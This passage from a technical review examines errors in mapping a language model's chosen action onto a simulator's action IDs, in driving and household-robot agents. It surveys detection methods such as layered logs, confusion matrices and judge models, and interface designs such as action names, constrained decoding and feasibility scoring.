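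Anvar and colleagues told the model to answer with only a number, so their driving results don't show whether cautious actions came from a preference for caution or from a mapping error. The prompt also encouraged caution: it put safety first, allowed slowing down "when unsure" and permitted lane changes only if they clearly improved safety or avoided slower traffic.

The speeds cannot be due only to lane changes turning into IDLE. IDLE does not slow a car down, so if the models had otherwise driven normally, the cars would have kept their target speeds. Unless Gemma's drives began at about 20 m/s, the simulator must have received SLOWER early in most of them.

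A second experiment in the same study gives better evidence. A reinforcement-learning program drove the car, and the language models only rated its actions during training. For each action, the model received a description of the action, plus the car's speed and the time to collision in its lane before and after the action. It returned a score from 0 to 10, which became part of the program's reward. The model did not choose an action ID, so a mistake with the action table could not affect its ratings.

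Anvar and colleagues tried three methods of combining these ratings with the simulator's own reward. With Gemma's ratings, the program drove slowly under all three methods, averaging between 22.2 and 22.6 m/s on the highway after 50,000 steps. That supports caution as the explanation for Gemma's own driving. With Qwen's ratings, the program averaged 23.2 m/s under one method. Under the other two it averaged 27.0 and 27.8 m/s, slightly faster than without ratings, and changed lanes about eight times per drive.

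Qwen therefore did not consistently penalise speed or lane changes when it judged someone else's driving, yet it almost never changed lanes itself. A mapping error could explain this. But the rating prompt left out the neighbouring lanes, so Qwen had little information for judging a lane change. Training results of this kind can also vary a lot from run to run. The evidence for caution is good for Gemma but weaker for Qwen.

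### Prompts that put idling first

Designers can also build a preference for idling into the prompt. In *Robust RL with LLM-Driven Data Synthesis and Policy Adaptation for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to drive in highway-env. They instructed the model to "check idle action as FIRST priority", to consider slowing down last, and not to change lanes often.

In the printed decision, the car was driving at 16.7 m/s and the vehicle ahead was 40 m away at 18.1 m/s. The model checked whether keeping its speed was safe, found that it was, and chose IDLE without checking whether it could speed up. DiLu, also using GPT-3.5, was given a very similar scene, at 16.0 m/s with a vehicle 44.63 m ahead at 17.15 m/s. It checked acceleration first, found it safe, and stopped there. The two prompts differ in other ways too, but in both cases the model took the first safe action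 it checked, so the order of the checks may well have determined which action it chose.

A prompt that favors IDLE makes mapping errors harder to notice. If IDLE is the intended action in 80% of decisions, an interface that turns every action into IDLE is still correct 80% of the time. A long series of 1s (IDLE) in the log then looks as if the model is following its instructions.

The effect can carry over to programs trained on the language model's driving. Wu and colleagues recorded 15,000 steps of GPT-3.5's driving and used them to train a smaller, faster program. On a three-lane road, one version of this program earned an average reward of 14.18 after training on the recordings, compared with 3.66 after training on random driving. But the training method also favours actions that appear in the recordings, so a habit of idling can pass to the new program.

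The effect of a mapping error on such training would depend on which action is recorded. If the recording contains the action that ran, the training data include too many examples of IDLE, but the program still learns correctly what IDLE does. If it contains the action that the model chose, the program learns a false effect, such as LANE_LEFT leaving the car in its lane. This is an inference from the method, since Wu and colleagues do not report such errors.

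### When an agent learns from the wrong record

DiLu also learns from its own drives, but it stores them as text. After a collision, it gives a second model, GPT-4, the scene description and the reasoning behind the decision. It prompts GPT-4 to explain the mistake, write corrected reasoning with a new decision, and suggest how to avoid the mistake in future. DiLu stores the corrected version in its memory and can later give it to the driving model as an example in a similar scene.

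This worked for the collision with car 408, where the original reasoning was wrong. GPT-4 calculated a time to collision of 0.22 seconds and changed the decision to braking.

The method assumes that a collision means a bad decision. Suppose the model soundly decides to move left, but the simulator runs IDLE and the car hits the vehicle ahead. The inputs that Wen and colleagues describe for GPT-4 do not include the action the simulator ran. They did not test this case, so what follows is an inference. GPT-4 would receive a sensible decision to change lanes, a report that the drive ended in a crash, and an instruction to find the mistake. It might attribute the crash to too small a gap in the left lane and change the decision to braking. DiLu would then store a warning against a lane change that never took place.

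In similar scenes, the driving model would receive that warning and decide to change lanes less often. The interface would still be faulty, and the model's decisions would be worse too. Collisions might even fall, because a model that no longer decides to change lanes no longer triggers the fault, and this would make the false correction look successful.

Drives without a collision can mislead the agent too. DiLu takes several decisions from each successful drive and stores them directly as good examples. If a mapping error had turned the dangerous lane change towards car 408 into IDLE, the car would probably have continued safely. The memory could then have kept "Turn-right" and its faulty reasoning as a good example. If the model later copied that reasoning, the interface might carry out the lane change.

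A few false memories could matter, because DiLu's memory is small and strongly affects how it drives. With 20 stored experiences, the median drive lasted 10 steps before a collision. When Wen and colleagues added 6 corrected decisions, the median rose to 21.5 steps. With 12 decisions from successful drives as well, it was 24.5. The added memories were probably mostly sound, since they helped, but the experiment shows that six entries can greatly change the model's driving.

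GPT-4 might sometimes recognise that the original reasoning was correct, especially if it also saw the later scenes and noticed that the car had never left its lane. A stronger model would probably do so more often. But either model would be prompted to find a mistake in the reasoning, with no way to answer that the decision was right but the wrong action was executed.

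## How can a mapping error be found?

An ordinary simulator log contains only the action that ran, so an action silently substituted by the mapping looks like the model's decision. To find a substitution, a researcher needs five separate entries for each decision: the stated intention, the model's raw output, the action the parser extracted, the action the simulator executed and the observed effect. In this constructed log line, the car is in lane 2 and the lane to its left is lane 1.

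| Stated intention | Raw output | Parsed action | Executed action | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| turn left (change to the left lane) | "Lane 1 is clear, turn left: 0" | 1 | IDLE | target lane 2 before, 2 after |

Comparing the raw output with the parsed action shows the error, because the model wrote 0 and the parser returned 1. The parser took the first digit in the reply, which was the lane number. A log with only the last three entries would look correct, since 1 stands for IDLE and the car kept its lane.

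Other faults show up between other entries.

| Entries that disagree | Where to look |
|---|---|
| stated intention and raw output | the model attached the wrong number to its decision |
| raw output and parsed action | the parser |
| parsed action and executed action | the action table, a fallback action or a safety override |
| executed action and observed effect | a command the simulator ignored, or the low-level controller |

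This works only if no entry overwrites another. When a reply contains no usable action, the parsed action should be recorded as "none", even though the software then runs IDLE. In highway-env, the executed action is recorded as LANE_LEFT even when the command had no effect, which can be detected only from the unchanged target lane.

A program can copy most of these values directly, but the stated intention is harder to record. A search for the word "left" would also match "the left lane is clear, but I will stay here". The designer can require the model to state its decision on a separate line. Another option is to have a second model extract the decision from the reasoning, but this adds the second model's mistakes to the log.

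### Supplying the decision

Normal driving is a slow way to test the grounding step, because a model may decide to change lanes only once in many drives. Often, nobody knows for certain what the model decided. A researcher can instead give the model finished reasoning that ends in "I will change to the left lane" and lacks only the action ID, as in the editing test suggested earlier for DiLu. The model adds the ID, and the parser and the simulator then handle the reply as usual.

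A confusion matrix shows how often each intention led to each action. This one is invented, with 100 trials per intention.

| Intention | LANE_LEFT | IDLE | LANE_RIGHT | FASTER | SLOWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| change to the left lane | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| keep lane and speed | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| change to the right lane | 0 | 2 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| speed up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| slow down | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 97 |

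The grounding step is correct in 455 of 500 trials, or 91%, even though it loses 40% of lane changes to the left. Overall accuracy would hide this fault even more on a quiet road. If the model decided to keep its lane and speed 90% of the time and chose the other four actions equally often, the grounding step would be correct in 98.9% of decisions.

The pattern can also suggest the cause. Counting from one would move every result one column to the right, except "slow down", which would raise an error. A fallback action would put failures in the IDLE column. A split like 60 to 40 suggests that the result depends on something in the scene, so the next step would be to divide the first row by the car's starting lane. If all the trials from lane 1 were correct and all those from lane 2 ended in IDLE, the parser would probably be reading the target lane's number as the action's number.

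A clean result needs more trials than one might expect. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no error in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of roughly

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 100 trials without an error, the rate could therefore still be as high as 3%. Showing that a system meets the 0.17% limit calculated earlier for DiLu would take about 1,800 error-free trials.

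The test can also be too easy. "I will change to the left lane" is clearer than much of what a model writes, so a parser that handles it may still fail on a long reply full of distances and lane numbers. The test should therefore include reasoning copied from real drives. It should also include cases where the car is halfway through a lane change and the correct action for "I will change to the left lane" is IDLE.

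### Shuffling the action IDs

A researcher can also renumber the actions in the prompt and change the lookup table to match. A model that decides to move left should write 0 under one numbering and 3 under another, and the car should do the same thing both times. If each prompt shifts all the numbers by one place, five prompts are enough to give every action every number once.

Changing the table that assigns numbers to actions exposes code that still uses the old table and a model that tends to choose a certain digit or has memorized highway-env's default numbering. To tell a bias toward a digit from a bias toward a place in the list, the researcher can first renumber the actions without moving them, then reorder the list without changing any action's number.

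An action may change because the model decided differently the second time, rather than because of a mapping error. Repeating the same prompt, as in the test on movie reviews described earlier, shows how often the action changes without a change in the prompt. Supplying the decision instead of letting the model make it removes most of this uncertainty.

Shuffling cannot detect faults that don't depend on the numbers. If the parser fails on every reply and the software always falls back on IDLE, the action stays the same under all five numberings, so a completely broken interface gets a perfect score. A model that confuses left and right may also do so under every numbering. Shuffling may also overestimate the normal system's error rate, since a model that knows the default table could do better with it than with any other.

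### Comparing the lane before and after

Mapping errors can be found without relying on the action table by checking how the car responds. After a decision to move left, highway-env's target lane index should fall by one, and the car should reach that lane shortly afterwards. If the index stays the same or rises by one, an error occurred somewhere between the model's decision and the car's movement. This check catches lane changes that the simulator ignored and tables that swap left and right.

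Comparing targets is safer than comparing the car's actual lane and speed, because earlier commands still take effect under IDLE. For example, a car at 22 m/s with a target of 25 m/s keeps accelerating under IDLE, and someone who looks only at the speed might conclude that FASTER had run.

The check misses substitutions that have the same effect as the intended action. For example, FASTER and IDLE are indistinguishable when the target speed is already at its maximum. The error does no harm then, but the same fault could matter at a lower speed. The check also requires the stated intention, because without it a researcher can confirm that IDLE had its expected effect but not that IDLE was the intended action.

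Models that output a path have no target lane to compare, so researchers must rely on cruder checks, such as the direction test described earlier.

### Why standard error counts can miss it

Benchmarks for simulated household robots also check whether a plan runs and whether it achieves its goal. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 language models this way in two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. It tested one ability at a time and supplied the rest from existing data or tools. The models are now obsolete, but the error classes are still useful. The table shows how often each class of error occurred when GPT-4o planned a sequence of actions.

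| Error class | What goes wrong | VirtualHome | BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| parsing | software cannot read the plan | 1.0% | 0% |
| hallucination | the plan names an object or action that does not exist | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| argument number | an action has too many or too few objects | 0.7% | 0% |
| wrong order | the steps come in an order that does not work | 0.3% | 9.0% |
| missing step | the robot reaches into a closed box | 15.1% | 36.0% |
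| affordance | the object does not allow the action | 0% | 1.0% |
| additional step | the robot opens a box that is already open | 2.3% | 0% |

None of these classes covers a valid action that the model did not choose. Suppose a model decides to open the fridge, but its output opens a cabinet. The cabinet exists and can be opened, so this step causes no error. When the robot then reaches for the milk, the benchmark records a missing step, as if the model had left out opening the fridge.

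Most missing steps are probably real planning mistakes, because Li and colleagues found that models often overlooked what an action requires. But we can't tell from the count alone which missing steps are mistakes and which come from substitutions. The cause is also unclear when a plan runs but misses its goal. In VirtualHome, 81.3% of GPT-4o's plans ran without an execution error and 71.5% completed the task. Either a bad plan or a wrong but valid action could explain some of the difference.

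### A second model as checker

*HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors of agents that operate phone and computer screens into eight types. One type, called "context", covers contradictions between the reasoning and the final action. It also covers reasoning that contradicts the list of available actions or the record of past ones, so its frequency is not the rate of mapping errors.

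Jin and colleagues used other models as judges, which they first tested on examples labelled by human experts. A judge's credibility is the share of examples in which the judge named an error type that the experts had also chosen. The researchers then used the judges to measure how often three agents made a serious error of any type, on tasks chosen because agents often fail at them.

| Judge | Credibility | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GUI-Owl-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
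|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.814 | 57.5% | 54.5% | 41.3% |
| Seed 1.8 | 0.688 | 56.6% | 39.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.600 | 56.7% | 41.8% | 40.2% |

The judges report similar rates for two of the agents, but for GUI-Owl-7B the most credible judge reports a much higher rate than the others. A majority vote would follow the two less credible judges. Those judges' yes-or-no decisions may be better than their credibility suggests, because naming the exact type of error is harder than noticing that there is one. A researcher who used only one judge could still get the ranking wrong, because Gemini 3 rates GUI-Owl-7B as clearly worse than UI-TARS-1.5-7B, while the other two judges rate them about the same.

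*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, July 2026) tests a checker called Pinocchio on driving. The driving model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre and names it with two labels, one for speed and one for direction, such as "yield" and "lane keeping". It then outputs a path of 24 points covering six seconds. Pinocchio judges five links in this chain separately, including whether the path carries out the named manoeuvre.

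Half of the study's 40,000 records contain a deliberate fault. In 2,500 of them, the researchers replaced the named manoeuvre with one from another record. In about 3,300 more, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose a manoeuvre that fits neither the path nor the scene. For example, a car whose path goes straight along a country road might get the label "turn left". The remaining faults are in the scene description, the justification or the path.

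Gemini then labelled each link in every record as consistent or inconsistent, and Pinocchio, a much smaller model, was trained to reproduce these labels. The table gives Pinocchio's *balanced accuracy* on 250 annotations not used in its training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of consistent links it accepts and the share of inconsistent links it rejects, so a checker that accepted everything would score 0.5. The last column shows how often Gemini's label matched the majority of four human raters, excluding ties.

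| Link | Pinocchio's balanced accuracy | Gemini matches the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| image to scene description | 0.81 | 78 of 90 |
| scene to justification | 0.78 | 79 of 91 |
| justification to named manoeuvre | 0.94 | 90 of 95 |
| named manoeuvre to path | 0.88 | 83 of 94 |
| justification to path | 0.90 | 83 of 94 |

The checker did best on the link between justification and manoeuvre, which comes closest to comparing intention with action. But these figures combine deliberate and natural faults, and Foutter and colleagues give no separate detection rate for the corrupted manoeuvres. The figures also measure agreement with Gemini, whose judgements sometimes differed from those of the human majority.

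An accuracy of 0.88 produces many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a checker catches 88% of mapping errors and wrongly flags 12% of correct actions. In 1,000 decisions with a 2% error rate, it would catch about 18 of the 20 errors and raise about 118 false alarms, so only 13% of its alarms would be real. The checker would be useful for choosing which log entries a person should read, but its alarm rate would greatly overestimate the error rate.

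The check is also weak when a model's reasoning is vague. Gemini is instructed to report a mismatch between justification and manoeuvre only if the two unambiguously contradict each other, and to count a brief or imprecise justification as compatible. A model that writes "proceed with caution" before every manoeuvre would therefore rarely fail the check.

Judging each link separately helps locate a fault. Foutter and colleagues had Gemini assess their driving model, before any reinforcement learning, on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. The named manoeuvre fitted the justification in 95.1% of cases, but the path matched the named manoeuvre in only 60.1%. Most of the loss comes after the label, so converting sentences into labels more accurately would help this model little. As with AutoVLA's paths, consistency does not prove that the reasoning produced the action.

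A judge that reads a whole run has a harder task than one that checks a single decision. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models to find the step responsible for a wrong answer in runs averaging 7.6 steps. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found it in 41.1% of cases. When the fault was in tool use, such as a wrong argument in a command, five leading commercial models averaged 11.6%. Random guessing scored 7.2%.

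A current judge could probably do better than these results. The models date from 2025, and Liu and colleagues made the test harder by removing every run on which four judge models fully agreed. Human annotators also found the task difficult, and at first agreed on the responsible step only 77.9% of the time. For a driving system, it therefore makes sense to have the judge compare one intention with one action, while ordinary code checks the numbers and lanes.

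### Replacing one part with a perfect one

Liu and colleagues define the step responsible for a wrong answer as the earliest one whose correction would make the final answer right. A researcher can apply the same idea to a faulty grounding step by replacing it with a perfect version, leaving the rest of the system alone and measuring how much the results improve.

In *TESS*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with a planner for household tasks in VirtualHome. A language model first translates the instruction into conditions that a program can check, such as "the plate is on the table". The agent explores the home until it has found the objects it needs. A search algorithm then looks for a series of actions that meets the conditions. It predicts what each action would do by running Python functions, which a language model also wrote. This prediction is the "simulation" in the table.

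| Translation | Simulation | Limit on search | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| language model | language model | 500 steps | 80.0% |
| perfect | language model | 500 steps | 82.0% |
| perfect | perfect | 500 steps | 92.5% |
| perfect | perfect | none | 100% |

The translation was 96.0% accurate, and making it perfect raised success by 2.0 points. Making the simulation perfect as well added another 10.5 points. Someone who had noticed only the translation errors might have worked on the part with less to gain.

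Translation failed in 40 of 1,000 tasks, but correcting it gained only about 20 tasks. Some errors were harmless. For example, when told to close a dishwasher, the model also required the agent to be near it at the end, which did not prevent a valid plan. Other errors made the task impossible. When told to grab two objects and put them inside something, the model sometimes required the agent to still be holding them at the end. When told to move a bag so that it "sits on" a shoe rack, the model chose a relation reserved for the agent sitting on furniture.

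The simulation's generated functions predicted most actions correctly but left out special cases, such as the rule that an agent with both hands full cannot operate anything else. These mistakes resemble a driving model's failure to account for which commands highway-env will not execute.

The measured benefit of correcting each part depends on the order of the corrections. If a task fails because both the translation and the simulation are wrong, correcting the translation alone doesn't fix it, and all the improvement is attributed to the later correction of the simulation. Xu and colleagues corrected the translation first, and might have found a larger benefit if they had corrected it last. The benefit also depends on the language model. With a smaller model, translation was 89.1% accurate, and making it perfect raised success from 80.2% to 84.8%.

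TESS translates an instruction into goals once per task, so its 96.0% accuracy is weak evidence of how often a model picks the wrong action ID. A driving system has to convert every decision into an action. If each conversion were 96.0% accurate and errors were independent, only 29% of 30-decision drives would contain no mapping error.

To apply the method to a system like DiLu, a researcher could have the model write its decision on a fixed line and let a tested program, which knows the target lane and speed, choose the action. The researcher would then run the normal system and the corrected one from the same starting positions. The difference in average reward estimates how much the mapping errors reduce the reward.

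This comparison needs many drives, because one changed action alters all the traffic that follows. If the normal system completes 87% of its drives without a collision, as Qwen3-14B did on the highway, then with 100 drives for each version, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of almost 5 points. An improvement of 2 points would be too small to distinguish from chance, and detecting it reliably would take more than 2,000 drives with each version. A layered log can reveal the same fault on the first drive in which it occurs.

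## Which action interfaces reduce the error?

### Names in place of numbers

Many mapping errors occur only because the model has to write a number. If it writes LANE_LEFT and ordinary code looks up the name, the model can't select the wrong action by counting from one, two projects' numbering tables can't conflict, and the parser doesn't have to find the right digit among several lane numbers. Dorbala and Manocha's household agents produced more valid actions once the software looked up names instead of IDs.

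Action names do not help with errors of meaning. For example, a model that confuses the driver's left with the left of the picture will write the wrong name. The parser can also pick the wrong name from a reply such as "LANE_LEFT is unsafe, so LANE_RIGHT". The name therefore needs a fixed place in the reply.

Some interfaces ask for both the name and the ID, and the software can reject replies in which they disagree. Suppose a model gets the ID wrong in 2% of decisions and the name wrong in 1%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.02% of decisions, and the check would reject nearly all other replies with an error. But a model that has just written the wrong name will probably add the matching ID. About 1% of decisions then still go wrong, as with the name alone, and the check also rejects some replies whose name was right. The check is much more useful if the second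 entry adds new information, such as the number of the lane the car should end up in.

### The nearest permitted action

Looking up names fails when a model describes an action in its own words. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, matched such descriptions by meaning. They had GPT-3 and Codex, two early OpenAI models, plan household tasks in VirtualHome, which permits 47,522 different steps. A smaller language model converted the planner's phrase $\hat{a}$ and every permitted step $a$ into embeddings, and the software compared their directions:

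$$C(\hat{a}, a) = \frac{f(\hat{a}) \cdot f(a)}{\|f(\hat{a})\|\,\|f(a)\|}.$$

Here $f$ is the embedding, and $C$ is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The software added a term to the score for the probability the planner had assigned to its phrase, then chose the permitted step with the highest total.

| Model | Executable plans, before and after | Plans judged correct, before and after |
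|---|---|---|
| Codex (12 billion parameters) | 18.1% → 78.6% | 64.9% → 54.9% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 7.8% → 73.1% | 77.9% → 66.1% |

Far more plans ran, but human judges thought fewer would complete the task. The standard errors were 5 to 8 points, so either drop alone could be due to chance. A real loss is still likely, because both models lost 10 points or more and Huang and colleagues found mistranslations when they examined the plans. Matching accounts for only part of the gain in executable plans, because Huang and colleagues also chose a more relevant example for the prompt and fed each translated step back to the planner. With those two changes but no matching, 31.5% of Codex's plans were executable.

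Compound instructions, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", caused some of the mistranslations because no single permitted step covers them. Like the classifier in Wagner and colleagues' study, the formula returns the best match even when it is a poor one. In highway-env, "let the blue car pass, then go left" would probably match LANE_LEFT, and the car would pull out in front of the blue car.

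The method therefore needs a score threshold below which it rejects a match. Huang and colleagues ended the plan when the best score was too low, but plans that ended too early were another main source of errors, partly because VirtualHome lacks some necessary actions. A threshold also doesn't catch near ties. If LANE_LEFT scores 0.83 and LANE_RIGHT 0.81, both pass a threshold of 0.7 even though their scores differ by only 0.02, so a driving interface would also need a minimum gap between the top two scores. With only five actions, a human-checked list of synonyms is simpler and safer.

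### A translator that can refuse

In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 planned chores for a household robot. Its steps did not always follow the required format, so a second GPT-4 call translated them into that format. The translator could also return "Not able to translate due to missing information". Its prompt illustrates this with an instruction to put mashed apple on a plate that does not give the plate's location. When a step lacked information, the software reported the invalid step to the planner and asked for a revised plan.

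A language model can detect missing information that a similarity score would ignore, but it can also fill the gap with something plausible. In the first of the printed prompt's four worked examples, for instance, an instruction to put a bowl on `dining_table_1` becomes "put bowl_1 in/on side_table_1". The side table comes from the sample that shows the required format. This is probably the prompt writer's mistake, but it gives the translator an example of replacing an object without reporting the change. Guan and colleagues give no error rate for the translator, so its effect is unknown.

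### Restricting what the model can write

A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In *constrained decoding*, software gives zero probability to every token that would break the required format and scales up the probabilities of the others. The format can be a grammar, a function call or a JSON schema, which lists the fields and values that a structured record may contain.

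Restricting a model's reply to valid actions guarantees that the simulator can execute the reply, but not that it is the action the model intended. For example, highway-env numbers its actions from 0 to 4. If a prompt numbers them from 1 to 5, the only visible sign of the mismatch is the error message when the model replies 5 ("slow down"). Restricting the reply to the digits 0 to 4 removes that message, because the model then has to write a different digit.

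Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the difference between valid and correct calls on requests that require calling a function with the right arguments. With a schema, the share of valid calls from Qwen3-8B rose from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid calls every time, so the schema changed nothing for them, and about 45% of their calls were still wrong. A current large model would make fewer mistakes than these three small ones, but not because of the schema.

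Restriction can also move probability from one action to another. Suppose a car is in the leftmost lane, so the software forbids LANE_LEFT, and the model writes each lane change in two pieces, "LANE_" and then "LEFT" or "RIGHT". The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Action | Model's probability | LANE_LEFT removed, the rest scaled up | Restricted token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LANE_LEFT | 60% | 0% | 0% |
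| IDLE | 30% | 75% | 30% |
| SLOWER | 8% | 20% | 8% |
| LANE_RIGHT | 2% | 5% | 62% |

The software cannot forbid "LANE_", because LANE_RIGHT begins with it. The model therefore writes "LANE_" with a probability of 62%, and then "RIGHT" is the only permitted continuation. The action it considered least suitable becomes the most likely one. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give the general formula:

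$$q(z) = \frac{p(z)}{\prod_t \alpha_t},$$

where $p(z)$ is the model's own probability for the output $z$, $q(z)$ its probability under restriction, and $\alpha_t$ the share of probability on permitted tokens at step $t$. For LANE_RIGHT, $\alpha$ is 1 at the first step and 0.02/0.62 at the second, so $q$ is 0.62.

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in a code-completion model. The model gave a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, a function since removed from the library. It gave 19.21% to the correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20% to an unrelated function, `matrix_power`. Under restriction, the probability of `matrix_power` rose to 57.70%, because the model had already written "matrix_" when the software ruled out "rank".

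*Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the size of the distortion depends on how much probability the model puts on forbidden outputs. Listing only the available actions in the prompt should therefore help by making the model less likely to choose a forbidden one. Li and colleagues let the software go back and replace earlier tokens when most of the probability is on forbidden continuations. With five actions, it is easier for the software to calculate the probability of each complete name before choosing, or for the designer to use names that start differently. Single digits also avoid the problem, which is one advantage over names.

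Even the correct scaling would most often run IDLE in the example, although the model had preferred a lane change. When the preferred action is unavailable, rejecting the reply and reporting the reason keeps the failure visible. The permitted list should also include an answer such as "none of these". In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), a grammar that covered only part of a programming language pushed models towards programs they would otherwise rarely have written, and fewer of those programs worked.

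### Reasoning first, restriction last

Restricting a model's output from the first token can prevent it from working out its answer. Reddy and colleagues give an example where a model must solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and reply with a record containing only the answer. Under this restriction, it wrote 27, the intermediate value of 2x − 1. When it could draft freely first and only the final record was restricted, it gave the correct answer, 14. Across six models and four sets of maths and logic problems, drafting first raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%.

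Verma separated the effect of asking for JSON from the effect of enforcing it, using school maths problems.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Enforcement cost one model 1.2 points and another 25.3, so a designer has to measure the loss on the model that will actually drive.

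Enforcing an output format can make answers less accurate even when they are all valid. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B turn 200 requests into calendar entries. All the entries were valid with or without enforcement, but the share of correct ones fell from 91.5% without it to 48.0% with it. One request for a 30-minute meeting became an entry for 180 minutes. Nearly all the failures were in the duration alone, which suggests a problem with that field rather than a general loss of ability. Ray recommends letting the model solve the task freely and restricting the output afterwards. Ray's test of this advice is weak, because the code only repackaged the unrestricted answers and so had to reach the same 91.5%. The comparison by Reddy and colleagues is better evidence.

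Restriction can also raise accuracy. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks such as extracting data from a receipt. Restriction made every reply valid and raised content accuracy for four models. The fifth already had a perfect score. Most of these tasks involve copying values into fields and need little calculation, which probably explains the contrast with the maths results. Some errors of meaning remained. For example, on a task that required a web search and an email, the smallest model left out the email both with and without restriction.

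For driving, all this favours letting the model reason freely and then write a short restricted line. The order of the fields matters too. The function call in *HighwayLLM* lists the predicted coordinates before the reason for them. If the model fills in the fields in that order, the reason cannot influence the coordinates.

### Scoring what the robot can do

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, describe SayCan, a kitchen robot that needs no parser. Its language model does not write an action but gives each of the robot's skills a probability of being a useful next step. A separate program, trained by trial and error, estimates how likely each skill is to succeed in the current state. The robot runs the skill with the highest product:

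$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i)\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi),$$

where $i$ is the instruction, $\ell_\pi$ the description of skill $\pi$, $s$ the current state and $c_\pi$ the successful completion of the skill.

Human raters judged SayCan's plans correct for 84% of 101 instructions. The figure was 67% without the feasibility scores and 74% when free text was matched to the most similar skill, as in Huang and colleagues' method. The gap was widest on 11 tasks that depended on the current state of the robot and the kitchen, where SayCan scored 64%, the version without feasibility scores 18%, and the text-matching version 36%.

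Feasibility scores bring their own errors, which accounted for 35% of SayCan's failures. The scores can also override the language model's choice. Suppose a driving model gives LANE_LEFT 0.6 and SLOWER 0.3, but the feasibility program gives LANE_LEFT only 0.05, because a car is alongside, and SLOWER 0.9. The products are 0.03 and 0.27, so the car slows down. That is sensible if the other car is there. If the program's estimate of the gap is wrong, the system has replaced the model's choice with another valid action, and no error message appears. SayCan at least adds the chosen skill to the prompt, so the language model plans its next step from what the robot did. A driving system should also log both scores.

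### Asking when several actions remain plausible

An interface that keeps only the best-scoring option loses the information about how close the runner-up was. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) presents KnowNo, a method that keeps every plausible option. It uses *conformal prediction*, which sets a threshold from past cases with known answers. For example, the designer might set it so that the correct option clears it in 90% of those cases. In a new situation, the robot acts if only one option clears the threshold and otherwise asks a person, for example which of two bowls to put in the microwave. KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods it was compared with. The chosen success rate is guaranteed only if new situations resemble the past cases, which would be doubtful for a car that moves from a quiet motorway to a crowded one.

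When a car must make a decision every second, there is no time to ask the passenger. Instead, the car could carry out a decision only if another program agrees, as in the *HighwayLLM* experiment described earlier, where average collisions fell from 3.84 to 0.28. But that car stayed in its lane after every disagreement, while a standard car-following formula controlled its speed. Much of the improvement could therefore come from changing lanes less often. A comparison with a car that never changes lanes would help show whether it does.

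A model can also decline to choose, but some models do this much better than others. When none of the available functions fitted a request, Qwen3-8B correctly made no call in 91.5% of cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 79.0% and Mistral-7B in 46.0%, according to Verma. Llama and Mistral were almost equally good at choosing the right function when there was one, so a model's accuracy on that task is a poor guide to whether it will use an option such as "none of these".

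### Decisions written as code

A language model can also write the driving rules in advance, so that no text needs converting during the drive. *ADRD* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for highway-env with OpenAI's o3-mini. One copy of the model, the Planner, writes tactics in plain language, such as when to overtake and what to do if neither lane is free. Another, the Coder, turns them into a Python function that receives the traffic data and returns one of the five action names. After a collision, a third copy, the Summarizer, examines the tactics, the code and the cars' recent movements to decide whether the tactics or the code caused the crash.

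After a crash, DiLu always looks for the mistake in the reasoning. The Summarizer can attribute a failure only to the tactics or the code, so it can still be wrong if the fault lies in the simulator's interface.

Zeng and colleagues compared ADRD with DiLu, which also used o3-mini, and with a reinforcement-learning program. The table gives the average time without a collision over 20 drives.

| Traffic | Reinforcement learning | DiLu | ADRD |
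|---|---|---|---|
| normal, 4 lanes | 10.9 s | 23.0 s | 25.2 s |
| hard, 5 lanes | 8.6 s | 16.0 s | 16.8 s |
| extreme, 6 lanes | 5.5 s | 10.1 s | 13.6 s |

With so few drives, ADRD's lead over DiLu could be due to chance, especially in normal and hard traffic. The difference in speed is too large to be chance, since DiLu took 12 to 14 seconds per decision and ADRD's function took less than a millionth of a second.

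The larger benefit for mapping errors is that a programmer can test the function before the drive. Suppose the Coder assumes that lane numbers rise towards the left, when in highway-env they fall. The function might check lane 3 for a gap and then return LANE_LEFT, which moves the car from lane 2 to lane 1. A test with a single car in lane 1 would expose the fault. Without the test, the function would repeat the fault at every lane change, whereas a language model that decides afresh each time might make the mistake only occasionally.

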